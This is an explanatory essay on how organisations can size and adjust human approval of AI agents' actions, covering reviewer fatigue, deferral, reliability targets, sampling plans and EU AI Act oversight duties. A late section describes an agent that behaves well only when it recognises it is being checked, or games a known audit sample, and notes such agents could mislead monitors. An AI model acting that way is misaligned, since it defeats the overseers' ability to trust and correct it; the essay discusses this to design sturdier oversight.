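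That recommendation would be dangerous on its own. Suppose payments with a 0.5% risk of error lose an average of $250 each if nobody checks them. A careful reviewer prevents $200 of that loss for $50. A poor reviewer prevents only $34 for the same $50, so her check isn't worth its cost, but without it the company loses the full $250. Raising the detection rate from 13.6% to 80% would be worth $166 per payment. For a booking with a 5% risk of error, the same improvement would be worth less than $7. A company should therefore spend far more on the quality of review where the expected loss is high, for example by giving reviewers more time and independent evidence. If it can't improve the review, it may have to stop the agent from making those payments.

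Many developers use a simpler rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating an action if the agent's estimated chance of success is below a fixed level, the action is irreversible, or it exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions stand in for L, and they would escalate the $50,000 payment even if the agent were 99% sure of it. The fixed confidence level is cruder because it treats a $20 train ticket and a $2,000 flight alike if the agent is equally sure of both.

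### Errors that spread and reviews that queue

The threshold treats each action separately, but later actions often build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a simple model of this problem, in which every action carries the same risk. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, the harm per action grows with the share of actions left unreviewed.

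In the model's example, when the harm from an unreviewed action starts at 80% of the cost of a review, the best policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed, whereas the all-or-nothing rule would leave them all unreviewed. When the harm starts at about a third of the cost, the best policy leaves 78% unreviewed. These percentages depend on an assumed rate of spread and on the assumption that a review catches everything. The example still shows that a threshold calculated one action at a time will tend to be too high for long tasks.

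The burden of a review isn't fixed either, because it includes the time a request spends waiting behind others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to model people checking an AI's work. In its formula, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 - ρ), where ρ is the share of time reviewers are busy. If reviews take two minutes on average and their lengths vary about as much as the times between random events, the average wait is two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, eight minutes at 80% and 38 minutes at 95%.

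A busy reviewer therefore has a reason to let more through. Each extra check delays everything behind it, which raises c and, with it, the threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that scrutiny then falls when it would matter most. Missed errors can also come back as repair work and lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo's result is mathematical, and they did not test it on a real team.

An organisation can respond to a long queue of approval requests without lowering its standards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. If requests exceed that limit, the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers.

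### When reviewers get tired

So far, d has stayed the same however many actions a person reviews. Suppose instead that it falls as the reviewer tires. For example, an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, and four of them are harmful. Someone who reviews all 200 gets tired and catches 30% of the harmful ones, while someone who reviews only the 40 riskiest stays alert and catches 80% of the harmful ones they see. If three of the four harmful actions are among those 40, the results are as follows.

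| Policy | Harmful actions reviewed | Detection rate | Stopped on average | Let through on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 200 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Review the riskiest 40 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Cutting the approval density from 100% to 20% doubles the number of harmful actions stopped, but only if the right 40 actions are selected for review. A random 40 would contain 0.8 harmful actions on average, and the alert reviewer would stop only 0.64, about half as many as the tired reviewer who sees everything. Reviewing fewer actions stops more harmful ones only if the ranking selects at least two of the four harmful actions.

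Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this trade-off for a coding agent. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a threshold. The person's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, ℓ - C))

Here C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before tiring. A person with a capacity of 50 judges the first 50 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Their reliability falls to 50% at the 75th action and reaches its floor of 20% at the 90th.

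Harm can occur when the guard lets a dangerous action run without human approval, or when it escalates the action to a reviewer who is too tired to stop it. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's mistakes but increases the reviewer's, so the best rate is somewhere between escalating nothing and escalating everything.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
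|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation on 125 actions, with no human reviewers. Turan states that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. With a capacity of 125, the simulated reviewer would never tire, and escalating everything would let no dangerous action through. The 72% also can't be applied to an ordinary working day, because Turan chose mostly hard cases and about two-thirds of them were dangerous.

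Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is optimistic. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that giving people fewer reviews won't be enough if they review badly from the start.

### Which actions should go to a person?

When reviewers have time for only 40 actions, the best choice depends on the size of each possible loss as well as its probability. A 10% chance of a wrong $60 refund means an expected loss of $6, while a 1% chance of a wrong $5,000 refund means $50. Yu and colleagues show that the cheapest policy under a fixed budget is to rank cases by the expected saving from review, p × d × L - c in the notation used here, and to stop early if that saving reaches zero.

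In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and there was time to review 144. Whether answers were selected by risk alone or by the value of a review, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong. But about 102 of the wrong answers selected by value could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

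The comparison suits fact-checking better than approval, because Park and colleagues gave credit only for errors that the evidence could repair. A clerk can stop a suspicious payment without knowing the right amount. Their value ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were harder to repair. For approvals, the relevant quantity is d, the likelihood that the reviewer recognises the error.

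An AI system can also learn which cases to pass to a person, a technique called learning to defer. Training uses many cases, each with the right answer, the system's answer and a person's answer. The system is penalized for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it defers. It therefore learns to defer where the person is more likely to be right, which isn't always where it is least sure. If an agent is only 60% sure how to classify an expense and the clerk gets such expenses right 55% of the time, asking the clerk makes a mistake more likely.

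The same comparison gives a test for any escalation rule. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their river experiment, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time, because a 1% threshold sends people many predictions that the model already got right.

Most of these methods assume that a person's accuracy never changes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model people as improving while they warm up and getting worse as the number of cases grows. The system tracks how many cases it has passed on, so it might send a hard image to a fresh expert but classify an equally hard one itself at the end of a long session. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of human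 involvement, but the researchers simulated the experts, including how fast they tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) instead tracks a reviewer's changing reliability from observed outcomes, which an organisation can do only if it finds out which decisions were right.

### READY: choosing a reliability target

A company that can't put a price on an error can instead set a target for how often the work has to be right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a procedure for finding the cheapest oversight policy that meets such a target. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI developers.

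They demonstrate it on clinical audits. An agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and states its confidence as a percentage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define success. Here, the agent succeeds if its verdict matches the reference verdict.
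2. List the candidate policies. Each one accepts verdicts at or above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The agent has already finished by then, so the researchers can try every threshold on the same saved runs.
3. Pick the cheapest policy that meets the target. The researchers used 375 cases for this and added a margin of five percentage points, so a policy for a 76% target had to reach 81%.
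4. Freeze that policy and test it on 375 other cases. It qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is at least 76%.

The margin and the new cases guard against thresholds that score well by luck. If someone tries many thresholds on the same data, the one that scores best will often look better than it is. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the policies selected without the margin passed the final test, compared with 95% of those selected with it.

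Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on all 750 cases. On the cases used to choose the policies, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time by itself and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 147 of the 375 new cases (39.2%), and Sonnet 5 needed it for 111 (29.6%).

The difference comes mainly from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. A clinician who reviews Sonnet 5's least confident answers therefore spends less time on answers that were already right than one who reviews GPT-5.4's.

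Results from other systems show that accuracy alone is a poor guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so no threshold met the target with its margin unless every case was reviewed. GLM-5.2 needed review of just 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2% on the new cases, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

The exact gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less certain than the general point. Each system can use only the confidence values it states, so the share of cases needing review changes in jumps. The gap also depends on how success is defined. When success also required an audit without serious faults in its method, the two systems needed review of 46.9% and 41.6% of cases.

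### The reviewer in READY

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the cases sent to a person would end with the right verdict. If a share k of cases goes through automatically and the agent is right in a share a of those, reliability is

R = k × a + (1 - k) × 0.9

They are open about this, and they repeated the analysis with other values.

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end up right | Review needed for Sonnet 5 | Review needed for GPT-5.4 |
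|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are perfect, but the gap is 27 percentage points if reviewers are weaker. The assumed skill of the reviewers affects the result as much as the choice of agent does.

The 90% includes cases the agent had already judged correctly, so it isn't a detection rate, but the detection rate it implies can be calculated from the published results. Sonnet 5 was already right in about 61 of the 111 cases sent for review. To reach 90%, clinicians would have to correct about 39 of the 50 wrong verdicts, or 78%, without overturning any correct ones. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if they corrected 28% of the wrong verdicts, while GPT-5.4's would need them to correct about 56%. Neither policy would qualify at the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's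 experiment.

Clinicians may well do better than that. But the model also uses the same success rate for them regardless of how many cases they see or how hard the cases are. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter policy may send people a harder mix of cases. A hospital could replace the assumption with data by having clinicians review a sample of cases with known answers.

The target also needs scrutiny, because a reliability of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, none of the policies can exceed 90%. The basic target also treats every wrong verdict as equally bad, although Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation add a separate limit on severe losses. They tested only review at the end of a task. When a person steps in partway through, the agent's later actions change, so someone would have to run or simulate each policy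 separately.

### What the calculations need

The threshold formula needs a calibrated estimate of p, meaning that about 1% of the actions to which the agent gives a 1% risk of error are wrong. In the clinical audits, when the 16 systems answered "yes", their average confidence was 89% and they were right 86% of the time. When they answered "medically ambiguous", their average confidence was 80% but they were right 34% of the time. Calculating p from that confidence would have put the risk of error for these answers at 20% when it was 66%.

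READY avoids part of this problem because it only has to rank cases roughly by reliability and sets the threshold from observed results, whereas the formula needs the actual probability of error. In the river experiment, Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator that ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did. Yet using it cost 36% more than using a simple confidence rule, and it sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%. The estimator had to identify risks of around 1% from 1,195 days of data, which contained only about 100 errors.

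Lower thresholds need far more data. For the supplier payments, a company would have to check about 2,400 similar payments and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.125%. Even then, the estimate may not hold under new conditions. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, its test for unfamiliar data flagged every case. Sending every case to a person was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

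An estimate based only on the proposed action can also be far too low when the mistake came earlier. Wang and colleagues traced failures in groups of agents and found that 72% of the failed runs in their sample contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A program could look for such contradictions and, when it finds one, raise p for the actions that follow.

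The value of L is often a guess. Yu and colleagues call their cost ratio illustrative. Turan assumes that a missed catastrophe is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, and acknowledges that a smaller ratio could change the guard's best threshold. When L is uncertain, a manager can instead calculate the loss at which a review breaks even, c / (p × d). If a review costs $50, the risk is 1% and the detection rate is 80%, the break-even loss is $6,250. A manager who doesn't know what a leaked customer file would cost may still be confident that it would cost more than $6,250.

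People also disagree about which outcomes count as harm. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. If every action not labeled safe needed approval, the approval density would be 30% under the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% under the cautious one's.

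Turan had told the model to play different characters, so some disagreement was inevitable. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these characters did. But a better estimate of p wouldn't settle a dispute over whether an agent may install a new software package without asking. Someone with authority over the agent has to decide how much risk the organisation will accept, and record that decision before anyone calculates a threshold.

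## When can approvals be reduced, and when should they be restored?

How many approvals an agent needs depends on its error rate, which can change. A new version of the model may make fewer mistakes, or the shop may start selling furniture and receive refund requests unlike any its agent has handled. One response is graduated autonomy, in which the organisation starts with strict approval and relaxes it step by step as the agent shows it is reliable. Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended this approach and advised developers to base each change on the agent's measured performance. Utah has set up a similar phased trial for prescription renewals.

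*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can read data and edit files in the user's own project folders without approval, but a person has to approve every job they submit. The developers would let an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended only if they had evidence that it could do this reliably without correction. They are collecting records of failures and feedback to provide that evidence.

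An organisation needs a separate record for each kind of action. Under the scheme in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), evidence about one class of action doesn't count towards another. For the shop, 1,000 correct order lookups are no evidence that the agent can judge refunds. Some actions under the scheme always need approval, however well the agent does. Not every agent has to end up working without approval, either. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation, and concluded that higher levels of autonomy are not inherently better.

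### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the clerk checks 250 refunds and all of them are correct. The agent's error rate could still be above zero, because an agent that makes occasional mistakes can have a lucky run. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 - p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

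(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes no errors in n cases, the statistical rule of three puts its true error rate at no more than about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a clean record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a report of no complications.

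| Correct cases in a row | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row uses the exact formula because the approximation is poor for small n. This row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which criticises the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber work at Pheo, which makes software for controlling agents. They calculate that this practice requires 3 to 15 times less evidence than an operator's own stated policy would.

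A sample that contains an error can still put an upper limit on the error rate. With one error in n cases, that limit is about 4.7/n, so one wrong refund in 1,000 gives a limit of 0.47%. The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If 200 of the 250 refunds were for the same faulty kettle, the clerk has learned little about the agent's judgement of other products.

The limit also applies to a single action, and small risks add up over a long task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) includes a formula for this. If each step is correct with probability at least q when the earlier steps were correct, then all L steps are correct with probability at least q^L. An agent with 250 clean cases might still be right only 98.8% of the time, which guarantees only a 55% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. To guarantee at least a 90% chance of no mistakes between checks, someone would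 have to check the work at least every eight steps.

The rule of three can also be too cautious. The 1.2% is the highest plausible error rate, but the most likely rate is lower. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 250 clean cases is about 0.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper limit in further calculations can be counterproductive, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. If the shop has good evidence from a similar agent, using 1.2% to calculate its approval threshold could leave the clerk approving hundreds of refunds that didn't need human approval. That evidence is less useful when the new agent runs on a different model.

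### When the reviewer misses errors

A record can look clean because the reviewer missed the errors. If she detects each one with probability d, the chance that she reports none in n cases is (1 - dp)^n. The same derivation then gives

p ≈ 3/(nd)

If the clerk catches 80% of errors, finding none in 250 refunds supports an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the limit rises to 8.8%, and the clerk would have to review more than 1,800 refunds without finding an error to support a limit of 1.2%.

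The detection rate is uncertain. If a clerk catches eight of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be as low as 49%. Using that figure raises the limit for 250 refunds to 2.4%, so the shop should plant many more than ten errors before it relies on her record.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule under which an agent gains autonomy in a skill only if people correct it less often than three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit and a person authorises the change. Where a tested scoring program exists, the agent's work must also score well enough. Few corrections may mean that the reviewer has stopped looking, so they recommend regular checks with planted errors. The first requirement also means that an agent that never needed correction could never be promoted. They tested other parts of their system on 40 to 60 prompts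 per condition, with an AI model as judge, but did not test whether the rule promotes the right agents.

Other figures can show when a reviewer is being careless. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against giving an agent more autonomy if people approve more of its proposals without changes but also have to undo more of them later.

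### Checking the results as they come in

The rule of three assumes the shop decided in advance which 250 refunds to count. If the shop instead keeps counting until it sees 250 correct refunds in a row, even a poor agent will eventually qualify. An agent with a 2% error rate would take about 7,800 refunds on average. READY's final test on new cases protects against similar luck.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results or when she stops. The simplest works like a series of bets. Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent's error rate is below 1%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the rate is only 0.2%. Each correct refund multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each error multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, leaving one-fifth.

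If the true error rate is 1% or more, these bets don't make money on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence that the error rate is below 1%. The stake gets there after 373 correct refunds in a row, and each error adds about 200 to the number of correct refunds needed. With the rule of three, the shop would need only about 300 error-free cases to support the same limit, but it would have to choose those cases beforehand.

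Zhou and colleagues could sometimes reach a conclusion from 20 observations. That many observations are enough to expose a serious weakness, but not to show that an agent's error rate is below 1%.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Abraham Wald's older sequential test to check whether an agent has become worse. Distinguishing a 90% pass rate from an 80% one takes about 109 runs if the tester fixes the number beforehand. The sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90% of runs. If the agent has fallen to 80%, *AgentAssay* puts the average at 34, but Wald's standard approximation gives about 54. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses tests like those of Zhou and colleagues to decide whether an AI system may release its output.

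### Dodge's plan for moving between full checks and samples

Factories faced the same problem long before AI. In 1943, Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a plan for inspecting goods on a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out as a simple procedure:

1. Check every item until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the items.
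3. Return to step 1 as soon as a check finds an error.

The shop could use this plan for refunds, holding the sampled ones for approval and paying the rest automatically.

The plan's long-run cost depends on the agent's error rate. Suppose for now that the clerk catches every error she checks. An attempt at i correct refunds in a row succeeds with probability (1 - p)^i, so she needs 1/(1 - p)^i attempts on average. All but the last end in an error. Since errors occur once every 1/p refunds, the average length of full checking is

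u = (1/(1 - p)^i - 1)/p

During sampling, a refund is both wrong and checked with probability fp, so this phase lasts v = 1/(fp) refunds on average. The clerk checks all of the u refunds and a fraction f of the v refunds. The long-run share she checks is therefore

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 - f)(1 - p)^i)

The results for i = 250 and f = 10% are as follows.

| Agent's error rate | Share of refunds checked | Wrong refunds paid, as a share of all refunds |
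|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.11% |

A worse agent automatically gets more supervision. The last column never exceeds about 0.44% for any constant error rate. A poor agent may still reach 250 by luck, but the clerk goes back to checking everything once a sample contains an error. Dodge's plan therefore limits the average harm without requiring proof that the agent is good.

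The share checked also never falls below f. An agent that never made a mistake would still have 10% of its refunds checked, because the shop can't know that the next one will be right. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, noted that related plans also require a minimum amount of inspection, however good the quality. Later plans lower the sampling rate in stages after a good record, which means fewer checks but makes a decline harder to notice. An organisation can end most approvals this way, but it has to keep checking some of the work, because the plan has no way to return to full checks if sampling stops altogether.

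Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is that a single error brings back full checks, because frequent switching disrupts the work. A 1951 variant brings them back only if a second error turns up soon after the first. This tolerates isolated mistakes but reacts more slowly to a sudden drop in quality, so another variant also requires inspectors to check the next four items after any error. That suits agents well, because an agent that misreads a policy can issue several wrong refunds in a row.

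The plan works badly with careless reviewers. If they miss errors, the formula for F uses the detected error rate, dp, instead of the true rate, p. At a detection rate of 13.6%, an agent with a 1% error rate looks like one with a rate of 0.136%. The clerk then checks 13.5% of refunds instead of 58%, and the shop pays 98% of the wrong ones.

### How long a decline goes unnoticed

Suppose the agent has been working well and the clerk is auditing 10% of its refunds when its error rate jumps to 1%. She catches 80% of the errors she sees. The chance that any given refund is wrong, sampled and caught is

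0.01 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.0008

The first detection therefore takes 1/0.0008, or 1,250 refunds on average. At 20 refunds a day, that is about two months, during which the agent makes 12 or 13 errors. There is a 5% chance that the clerk finds no errors in the first 3,700 refunds, or about six months. With a detection rate of 13.6%, the first detection takes about a year on average.

The shop can work backwards from the delay it is willing to accept. To have a 95% chance of noticing the decline within N refunds, it needs an audit rate of about

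f = 3/(Npd)

For N = 1,000, this gives 37.5%. For N = 250, it gives 150%, so even checking every refund wouldn't be enough. A jump to a 1% error rate produces an average of only two or three errors in 250 refunds, so there may be none, or the clerk may miss them. Audits alone can't warn quickly of rare errors, so the shop should also watch for customer complaints and refunds that exceed the price of the order.

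### Events that should restore full review

Some changes make the old record a poor guide, and an organisation shouldn't wait for an audit to confirm it.

| Event | What people should check |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | Every class of action the change could affect |
| New kind of case | All cases of that kind |
| Serious incident | Every action of the same class until someone finds the cause |
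| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Future cases and a sample of recent approvals, with different or rested reviewers |

A new model version has no track record. *Soei* (2026) proposes a scheme for coding agents in which an agent automatically loses autonomy if its test results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Running the new version on saved cases can provide evidence quickly, but some changes come from outside the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that organisations move databases, change data formats and update the tools that agents use. If the shop's order system starts recording prices in cents, an agent that was right for a year could begin paying refunds 100 times too large.

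Weber and Taneja's system removes autonomy automatically when corrections become too common or cases too unfamiliar, but a person must authorise its return. This makes sense because an unnecessary return to full review usually takes up some staff time, while delaying a needed one can cause harm. They set the correction-rate trigger so that ordinary variation doesn't keep switching the agent between levels of autonomy.

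When the reviewers' detection rate falls, the shop needs someone else to do the checks, because more work would only tire the clerk further. It should also recalculate what the recent clean record proves, using her lower detection rate. A continuous sampling standard for industrial inspection from ASTM, a standards organisation, covers what to do when a second inspector finds a defect that the first one passed. It also requires action when full inspection goes on too long. For the shop, months without 250 correct refunds in a row would be a reason to repair the agent or withdraw it.

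### Rare disasters and agents that behave differently when checked

Ordinary cases provide little evidence about rare disasters. If the shop can tolerate a catastrophic error only once in 10,000 refunds, it needs about 30,000 refunds without one to show that the agent meets that limit. At 20 a day, collecting them would take more than four years, and the shop would probably have replaced the model by then. A good record can justify letting an agent pay $60 refunds without approval, but no realistic record could justify letting it empty the company's bank account. That action should still require approval or be impossible for the agent.

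Developers can test for some disasters directly. To see whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources, they split the task into steps and give the agent several tries at each. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what developers can conclude if the agent fails every try. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure sends it back to the start, developers can say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at a step is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts.

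The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to fail in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish. An agent that recognises when people are checking it might propose only correct refunds while the clerk approves each one, then behave differently once she stops. The record from the approval stage would then be worthless as evidence of how the agent behaves without approval.

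Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still limits the average share of errors when the error rate changes over time, though the limit is higher. In the worst case, the agent gets 250 refunds right during full checking and then gets every refund wrong during sampling. If the clerk checks 10% of refunds and never misses an error, nine wrong refunds go out on average before the clerk catches one. That is nine errors in every 260 refunds, or 3.5%, about eight times the limit for a constant error rate.

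An average of 3.5% may be tolerable for kettle refunds, but nine wrong decisions in a row could be disastrous in a hospital. The limit also holds only if the agent doesn't know which refunds the clerk will check. If it knows, it can get those right and all the others wrong, and even a larger sample would show no errors. The shop should therefore choose the sample at random after the agent has committed to its decisions, and keep the choice out of any system the agent can read.

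The clerk also needs evidence that the agent didn't produce. *The Ineliminable Anchor* proves that a monitor can't always detect a decline from a system's internal record alone, because a good run and a bad one can leave identical records. The agent's log might read "customer reported a broken kettle" whether or not the customer did. The clerk can phone a few customers or compare refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods to find errors that the log doesn't show.

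## Should approval rules follow the industry or the action?

A new agent has no track record, so an organisation needs another basis for its first approval rules. One option is to set a level for each industry, such as requiring human approval for 50% of an agent's actions in hospitals and 5% in shops. The other is to grade each action by how much harm it could do, whether anyone could undo it, how sensitive the information is and how unsure the agent is.

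### Minor and grave actions in the same building

In a single day, a hospital's agent might order printer paper and change a patient's insulin dose. A bank's agent might look up a branch's opening hours and release a $50,000 payment. Even a shop's agent could do serious harm by emailing the whole customer list to a stranger.

Suppose the hospital's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 20 of them could badly injure a patient. An industry rule requires approval for 50% of actions but doesn't specify which. If staff choose at random, they review 500 actions, including on average only ten of the dangerous ones. At two minutes each, the reviews take 16 hours and 40 minutes. If the rule instead required approval for the 20 dangerous actions, staff could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

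In the threshold formula, higher grades for severity, irreversibility and sensitivity raise the loss from an error, and a higher grade for uncertainty raises its probability. The hospital shouldn't simply average the grades, because on a scale of 1 to 5, an action that scores 5 for severity and 1 for everything else averages 2, the same as an action that scores 2 throughout. It is safer to require approval whenever any one grade is very high.

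Bosch and colleagues found both approaches in their interviews. One software company lets agents analyse and modernise old programs autonomously but keeps people in control of major design decisions. A retail bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. The bank's rule is easy to explain, but it uses up people's attention on harmless work.

### The case for industry rules

An industry rule can specify who may approve an action. If brokers need a licence, a regulator can revoke the licence of a broker who approves trades without reading them. Courts and insurers also need a standard for each field, because they judge mistakes against what competent people in that field normally do.

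Industry rules are also easier to enforce. A company that grades its own agent's actions has a reason to grade them low, because approvals cost money. An inspector can quickly check whether a qualified person approves every large payment, but checking whether the bank graded thousands of other actions correctly would take far longer. Regulators also struggle to compare agents because each institution has its own vocabulary for them, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. US banking agencies left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

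Some harms also can't be seen in a single action. Suppose a lender's agent considers 1,000 applicants from each of two districts. The two groups have similar finances, but the agent refuses 120 applicants from one and 80 from the other. Each refusal may have a plausible reason, so an employee who approves them one at a time won't notice the difference. A rule for lenders can require them to compare the totals. Agents can also do together what none can do alone, for example if one retrieves account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it.

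These are good arguments for industry rules about who approves, who is liable and what an organisation must record and compare, but they don't justify a single approval density for a whole industry.

### Which uses the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use, which is narrower than an industry and broader than an action. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk.

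The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include practical examples. Those on its *Essential Services* page show that some of an organisation's work can fall in the high-risk category while the rest does not.

| Organisation | High-risk use | Use that is not high-risk on these grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Valuing the property that secures the loan |
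| Insurer | Pricing a person's life insurance | Checking a health insurance claim |
| Emergency call centre | Ranking calls by urgency | Transcribing calls |
| Benefits office | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit | Translating an application |

A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. A chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular applicant is high-risk because its answers influence her decision. Some of the boundaries are debatable. The list includes systems that set insurance premiums but not systems that decide claims, even though a patient whose claim for surgery is wrongly rejected may lose far more than one who pays too high a premium.

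The draft guidelines also deal with harm that can't be seen in a single action. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A lender therefore couldn't escape the rules by dividing credit scoring among five agents.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act contains the duty of human oversight. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

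- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a safe halt.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Automation*).

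Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every action. A lender could let its system score 1,000 applications unattended, provided a trained employee can follow what it is doing, overrule it and stop it. Article 14 therefore mainly protects the power to intervene and lets the organisation decide what share of actions a person must approve.

It is also easier to show that an overseer has a stop button than that she would use it in time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Reviewers miss many errors in experiments, so a checklist alone would be weak evidence that oversight works.

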